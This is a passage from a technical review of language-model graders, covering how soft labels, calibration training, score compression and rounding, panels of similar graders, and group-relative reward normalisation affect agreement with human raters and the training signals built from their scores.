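where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p. A label of 70% therefore asks for a gap of 0.85, and a label of 99% asks for a gap of 4.6. If an overconfident grader writes 99% where people would split 70/30, the reward model learns a gap more than five times too large, and preference tuning then amplifies it.

Anthropic's researchers encountered this in 2022 when they developed Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. Soft labels, which keep the model's probabilities, worked better than hard ones when the model didn't write out its reasoning. When it did, the probabilities were mostly close to 0% or 100%. Wang, Zhang and Choi later found the same kind of concentration in graders.

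The researchers responded by limiting the labels to a fixed range. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range. At 60%, the largest reward gap a label can imply is 0.41. This protects the reward model from false certainty, but it is crude because it removes real differences in strength along with the exaggerated ones. For example, pairs that deserve 65% and 99% both get a label of 60%.

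### Graders trained on the range of human opinion

Before correcting a grader's probability, a user has to decide what it should measure. If 60% of readers prefer B, the chance that a random reader prefers B is 60%, but the chance that most readers prefer B may be close to 100%. If a grader outputs B 99% of the time, that figure is far too high for the first probability but may be right for the second. Training on majority labels teaches a grader to predict what most readers prefer, which is one reason its probabilities are a poor measure of how much readers disagree.

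Li, Li and colleagues trained graders to answer the first. One version used SFT on 5,000 pairs with ten judgements each, and learned to write the share of judges who preferred B. Another used reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one judgement each. It earned a reward of

1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the grader's stated probability that B is better and y is 1 if the judge preferred B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of judges prefer B, a grader that states 70% earns 0.79 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.70. Reporting the true share is the best policy, unlike in the yes-or-no case, where the best policy was to say "yes" every time.

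The reinforcement learning version had the better results. With it, Gemma agreed with the majority of judges 87% of the time and Qwen 86%, up from 81% and 74% when Li, Li and colleagues read the untrained graders' token probabilities. ECE for Qwen fell to 0.102, well below the 0.153 from temperature scaling. For Gemma it was 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.083 from temperature scaling, although the researchers say their methods beat every baseline on every measure. On PandaLM, a separate test, the trained Gemma agreed with human annotators 73% of the time and did better than GPT-4.

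The main weakness is that Li, Li and colleagues trained the graders on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of people. They prompted it each time to judge as a different randomly chosen persona, which resembles the method that produced too little variation in Jang and colleagues' survey test. If Gemini's personas also agree too often, the graders have learned to match a narrower range of opinion than people actually hold, and a low ECE against Gemini's labels wouldn't reveal this.

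In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used human labels to train the grader's token probabilities directly. Their data included summaries rated from 1 to 5 by experts and crowdworkers, comparisons of chatbot answers, and pairs of sentences whose logical relationship five annotators had judged. Training minimised the KL divergence from the human distribution to the grader's. If people split 60/40 between a 4 and a 5 and the grader puts 99% on the 4 and 1% on the 5, the divergence is about 1.2. If the grader also splits 60/40, it is zero. A smaller term in the loss, based on the most common human label, keeps training stable.

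Five annotators give only a rough estimate of wider opinion. If the public is split 60/40, there is about an 8% chance that all five will choose the majority's answer, and a grader that copied them exactly would then learn that opinion is unanimous. Chen and colleagues therefore trained against the least favourable distribution within a small distance of the observed one. They report that the resulting grader matched human distributions more closely, and was more accurate, than one trained on the most common label alone.

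This approach could help directly with bunched scores, because it trains the grader's probabilities for neighbouring scores, which a read-out needs. But it requires several human ratings of each item, which most grading datasets don't have. For a fixed total number of ratings, Li, Li and colleagues' results suggest that one rating on each of many items is better than ten on each of a few.

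## Whether bunched scores lose the ranking or only the scale

If a grader ranks items correctly but uses too little of the scale, a user can stretch out the scores instead of retraining the grader on human ratings, which takes a lot of data. If the ranking is also wrong, stretching the scores only enlarges the errors.

### Squeezing and rounding

Suppose five essays deserve scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but a grader shrinks each score's distance from 5 to 0.3 times its size, giving 4.4, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6. The order is unchanged and the correlation with the right scores is still 1, so anyone who knows the factor can recover the right scores.

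If the grader has to give whole numbers, the scores become 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Three of the ten pairs now tie, and no later adjustment of the scores can separate them. The correlation falls only to 0.89, so it would be easy to miss that the middle three essays are no longer ranked. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gives each one, can avoid this loss if those probabilities still reflect the difference between 4.7 and 5.3.

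Squeezing scores together can also damage the ranking without any rounding. Suppose real differences in quality give a grader's scores a standard deviation of 2, and random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores' correlation with true quality is then 0.97. If tuning shrinks the spread from real differences to 0.6 but leaves the error at 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.77.

Researchers often measure squeezing by the slope of a regression of the grader's scores on human scores:

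slope = r × (s_grader / s_human),

where r is the correlation and each s is a standard deviation. The squeezed scores above have a slope of 0.3 before rounding. But a grader with the full human spread and a correlation of only 0.3 has the same slope. Stretching repairs the first grader's scores and does nothing for the second's ranking, so a slope means little without the correlation.

Several audits from 2026 measured these quantities in tuned graders, but none compared a grader with its base model, so they can't show that tuning causes the scores to bunch.

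### Essay scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human marks were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all 12 models fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone who chose a grader by correlation would not have seen the difference in severity.

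The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked each essay, so the differences between graders are more certain than how far any grader was from a correct standard. For English essays, Sunkavalli used four sets from the public ASAP collection, in which two trained raters marked every essay. The two raters' average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the graders' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

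All 11 graders in the English test were harsher than the raters on every set. This fits poorly with the argument that preference tuning teaches models to please people with generous marks. But smaller models can be lenient. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave marks 23 points higher than people did on average, and Qwen2.5 7B gave marks 10 points higher. Without the base models' marks for comparison, neither result shows whether tuning made the graders harsher or more lenient.

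The ENEM scores also looked bunched. On average, the graders scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this is regression to the mean. Some essays reach the top fifth because a person happened to mark them generously, and any second marker would tend to score them lower.

Sunkavalli avoided this problem with the English essays by sorting them by one rater's marks and comparing the graders with the other rater. All 11 graders still squeezed the scores on two of the four sets. They did not squeeze scores on the third set, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. A correction fitted to one kind of essay could therefore make the scores for another kind worse.

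Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used 258 essays by learners of English, with six traits such as grammar and vocabulary rated from 1 to 5. They tested three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, as well as Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The slopes ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

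Even human raters don't reach a slope of 1, because they disagree. The slope of one rater's scores on the other's was 0.50. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the graders with the average of both raters, which is less noisy than one rater's scores. A grader as accurate as one rater should therefore have had a slope above 0.50 if it had not compressed its scores into a narrower range.

Much of the graders' disagreement with people came from scoring lower overall. About 36% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, compared with no more than about 4% of any grader's. Adding one point to every score raised exact agreement with the human ratings from 14% to 47% for OpenAI's model and from 30% to 60% for Gemini. The two human raters agreed exactly 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the one-point shift using the same essays, which overstates the improvement.

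They also calculated quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. Even after the shift, it was 0.31 to 0.48 for the graders, below the 0.50 for the raters. Jev came closest to keeping the ranking and losing only the scale. Its rank correlation with the average rating was 0.481, almost the same as the 0.483 between the two raters, though the average is a less noisy target than one rater's scores.

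How much a grader bunches its scores also depends on the criterion. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), 59% of Jev's humour scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20% of the average human scores. Jev's relevance scores were more spread out than people's.

### Dialogue and clinical scores

Four of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets contain chatbot dialogue. On three of them, the three language models gave lower scores than people did. On the fourth, the models' average scores were close to the human ones or slightly higher.

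A correction that improves scores on one dataset can make them worse on another. The three models rated how engaging replies were. On replies from PersonaChat, a collection of casual conversations, adding one point to every score raised the models' exact agreement with people from about 25% to 72–80%. On replies from Topical-Chat, where the conversations are about set subjects, the same change lowered agreement from 60–63% to 35–41%. The criterion had the same name in both datasets, and the ratings came from the same research project.

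In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked models that handle images to score 597 clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing that is not recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The drawings were divided almost evenly between the six scores.

GPT-5 avoided both ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It also lost some of the ranking at the top of the scale, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 that deserved a 5.

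Showing GPT-5 five scored examples at each level raised its accuracy on true 5s from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the clinical language from the prompt made its scores worse overall. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have passed on human annotators' reluctance to give extreme ratings, but they did not test this.

A language model can keep both the ranking and the scale when it scores clinical skills. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate communication skills and compared it with five human sources of ratings. GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the human consensus. They scored 0.75 on a measure that also penalises differences in level, the second-highest result of the six sources.

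### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

If several graders give similar scores, users may conclude that the scores are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using answers in Indian languages. Of the 42 graders in the study, 15 are off-the-shelf models, which the paper calls "base" although their developers had already tuned them. The other 27 are variants of three open models, made by further training, worked examples or calibration.

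The main comparison uses only five off-the-shelf graders, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. They scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight languages. Three people also rated each answer independently, so the researchers could measure how well the human raters agreed. The table gives average correlations between pairs of individual raters.

| | Two graders | Two people | A grader and a person | Graders' spread relative to people's |
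|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

On the first two criteria, which the study classes as subjective, the graders agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. The graders therefore share a standard that differs from the one people share. On task quality, which covers requirements a reader can check, the graders agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other.

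The model graders were compared with individual people, as people were with each other. Comparing the graders with the average of three people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's, would have raised their correlation on task quality from 0.42 to 0.52. They would then have appeared to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

The task quality result is encouraging for users who grade checkable work, but it comes from a single criterion. The boundary between checkable and subjective criteria is also debatable, because the study classes hallucinations as subjective even though readers can often check whether an answer contains invented facts.

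The last column shows that bunched scores and poor ranking are separate problems. Compared with human scores, the graders' scores were most bunched on task quality, where they agreed with people best. Mukherjee and colleagues also remapped each grader's scores to match the distribution of human scores while keeping the grader's order. This should have raised the correlations if a distorted scale had made them low, but they barely changed, so most of the shortfall was in the ranking.

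A second dataset, about community health, gives a similar result. Fourteen off-the-shelf graders judged which answer was better in each of 2,430 pairs, a task with no rating scale to compress. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. Some of this gap may come from unreliable human labels. The dataset doesn't identify individual annotators, so we can't measure how well people agreed with each other.

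### Training graders on human scores

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training could make graders score more like people. They trained three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on human ratings from the health dataset, then tested them on 405 other answers. The table gives averages across the three models.

| | Spread relative to people's | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
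| Off-the-shelf model | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| SFT on human labels | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.08 | 0.13 |

SFT more than tripled the spread, so the scores varied as much as people's did. But the correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, and worked examples had produced most of that gain without any training.

The researchers broke each change in the scores into parts. For two of the models, 17% to 30% of the change simply exaggerated the original ranking. For every model and method, at most 3.5% of the change moved the scores towards the human ones. Most of the rest reshuffled the answers in ways unrelated to human judgement. On the accuracy criterion, the trained graders spread their scores more than twice as widely as people did.

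The best result was a correlation of 0.18, from Sarvam-M, the smallest of the three models. The researchers trained it and then also gave it human-rated examples in the prompt, a combination they tried on no other model. The averages in the table use the best grader from each model family at each stage, which probably makes every method look slightly better than it is.

DPO added almost nothing, but it did not bunch the scores again. This suggests that DPO does not inherently bunch a grader's scores when its training data concern the quality being graded. The training data here came from the same health ratings, so this was not a test of the preference tuning that developers apply to chatbots.

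### Answers that divide people

Grading is harder when several answers are about equally good or people disagree about which is best. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied both cases with open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers.

One study compared the average human rating with scores from four language-model graders, six reward models and 56 language models. For the last group, the score was the probability the model assigned to the answer. All three kinds of score tracked the human ratings less closely for answers of similar quality and for answers on which people disagreed most.

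The first result partly follows from arithmetic. Suppose quality and a grader's random error each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If a researcher keeps only a set of answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.29, although the grader makes the same errors.

Disagreement among raters can have a similar effect. An answer can average close to 5 out of 5 only if most raters agree, so contested answers tend to have averages nearer the middle. The lower correlations therefore don't prove that graders make larger errors on contested answers. Either way, the scores are least informative to a user when the choice is close.

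### Pass marks

A pass mark depends on the scale, so a grader can rank essays well and still fail the wrong students. Sunkavalli observed this with Amazon's Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM essays. In 56% of all cases the grader failed an essay that people had passed, and in 1% it passed an essay that people had failed.

Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate how far below the human marks the grader scored, and added that amount to every score. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose to 16%. Total errors fell by more than half, to about a quarter of the essays. The remaining errors come from the grader and the human markers disagreeing about particular essays, which a constant shift can't fix.

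On one English set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays before any correction, with a typical figure of 66%. One trained rater, measured against the other's marks, wrongly failed 4%.

The harm from bunched scores depends on where the cutoff lies. In the clock test, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues treated scores of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. GPT-5's most common errors at the ends of the scale were scoring a 0 as a 1 and a 5 as a 4, and neither crosses the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors did cross it, and the model flagged as impaired 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5.

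If squeezing the scores keeps the essays in order, a user can move the pass mark instead of changing the scores. In the opening example, a pass mark of 6 becomes 5.3 on the squeezed scale. But after rounding, essays that deserve a 4, 5 or 6 all receive a 5, so no pass mark can separate them. This follows from the arithmetic, and none of the audits tested how often such rounding changes a real result.

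### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks systems by their average scores, which makes it less sensitive to bunching. If a harsh grader takes 100 points off every answer, the ranking doesn't change. Squeezing scores into a narrower range makes the gaps between systems look smaller but keeps their order.

Averaging over many answers can also recover differences between systems that rounding hides. Suppose two systems' squeezed scores average 5.2 and 5.3 before rounding, and each system's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. After rounding, most answers from both systems get a 5, but the better system gets more 6s and fewer 4s, so the averages are still about 5.2 and 5.3. A large test can therefore rank the systems correctly even if the grader often gives individual answers the same score.

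Some evidence supports this reasoning. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared graders' and people's ratings of language models on traits such as guardedness. For single answers, correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait. They rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model, from 0.60 to 0.78 for guardedness. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that graders often ranked its quality measures in the same order as people did, even when the absolute scores differed.

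Averaging scores reduces random errors but not errors that recur across answers. If a grader consistently favours one system's style, grading more answers will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Changing the grader partway through a comparison is a more immediate danger. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. A system graded after such an update would look much worse than one graded before it. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), which ranks systems that describe videos aloud, therefore recommends using the same grader for every system in a comparison.

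Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changed a leaderboard that ranked the graders by their agreement with people, not the systems being graded, and found no reversal larger than chance would produce. The test could have detected only fairly large reversals, so it gives little evidence about whether the correction would reorder chatbots with similar scores.

### Panels of similar graders

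Users often average several graders in the hope that their errors will cancel. This works for errors that differ between graders but not for errors they share. If each grader has a correlation r with people and the average correlation between graders is ρ, an average of k graders with equal spread has a correlation of

r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ).

As k grows, this approaches r / √ρ. If the graders correlate with each other at 0.36, even an unlimited panel is only about 1.7 times as good as one grader by this measure.

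Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores from every combination of their five graders. They report the results as angles, where 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. The results below are converted back to correlations with the average of two people's scores.

| | One grader | Two graders | Five graders | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
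| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Two graders did better than one person on task quality, but all five together did not match one person on the other criteria. By the formula, five people would reach about 0.62 on linguistic acceptability, so adding people would help much more than adding graders.

The study also concludes that no panel of such graders, however large, would match one person on the two subjective criteria. This claim is less secure because it assumes that each added grader brings about 0.6 times the gain of the one before. Under the standard formula, gains shrink more slowly, and a growing panel approaches about 0.42 for linguistic acceptability and 0.49 for hallucinations, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for one person. A very large panel might therefore roughly match one person, though it would still fall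 well short of a panel of people.

Other studies found the same pattern. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small graders had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with people, and agreed more closely with each other. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that one GPT-5 grader matched the average opinion about as well as two people did. Averaging several model graders helped only modestly, while adding more people helped substantially.

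Using graders of different designs may not solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch took the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong and checked how three language models judged them. The models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. Human raters disagreed on some of these cases, so the "wrong" answer was not always clearly wrong. Panels that took the middle score were never significantly more accurate than the best single grader.

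One possible reason is that models resemble each other more generally. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. Answers from different models to the same request had an embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random answers to different requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river or a weaver. But similar writing doesn't prove similar judgement. In the OLMo-2 and Zephyr experiments, tuning changed the models' stories considerably but hardly changed their taste as judges.

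### Reward signals

Developers also use graders' scores to train other models. In group-relative reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to one prompt and a grader scores them. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (score − m) / s,

where m is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

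If four answers all receive an 8, every score equals the average, so the group gives the model no signal about which answer to prefer. A finer read-out might turn the scores into 8.00, 8.00, 8.00 and 8.02. The advantages are then about −0.58 for the first three answers and 1.73 for the last, exactly the same as for scores of 2, 2, 2 and 10. Training has recovered a useful distinction if the extra 0.02 reflects better work. But if the 0.02 comes from a trivial feature of the wording, training gives noise the same weight as an eight-point difference.

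Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a uniform squeeze harmless. Scores of 4.4, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6 produce the same advantages as 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Ordinary RLHF doesn't do this division, so multiplying the rewards by 0.3 has the same effect as making β about 3.3 times as large, which keeps the optimum closer to the starting model. These results follow from the formulas, and their importance in practice depends on how often a grader gives equal or nearly equal scores.

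Jiang and colleagues also warn that a reward model may score one answer higher when people like both equally, and that training will then favour that answer. With β at 0.1, a false score gap of 0.41 would turn equal odds into odds of about 58 to 1 at the optimum, just as a real 60% preference would. They did not train a model to test this.

The most direct evidence that coarse scores affect training comes from the TrustJudge experiments, where finer scores produced slightly better models. However, GPT-4o judged those models and may share some of the graders' preferences.
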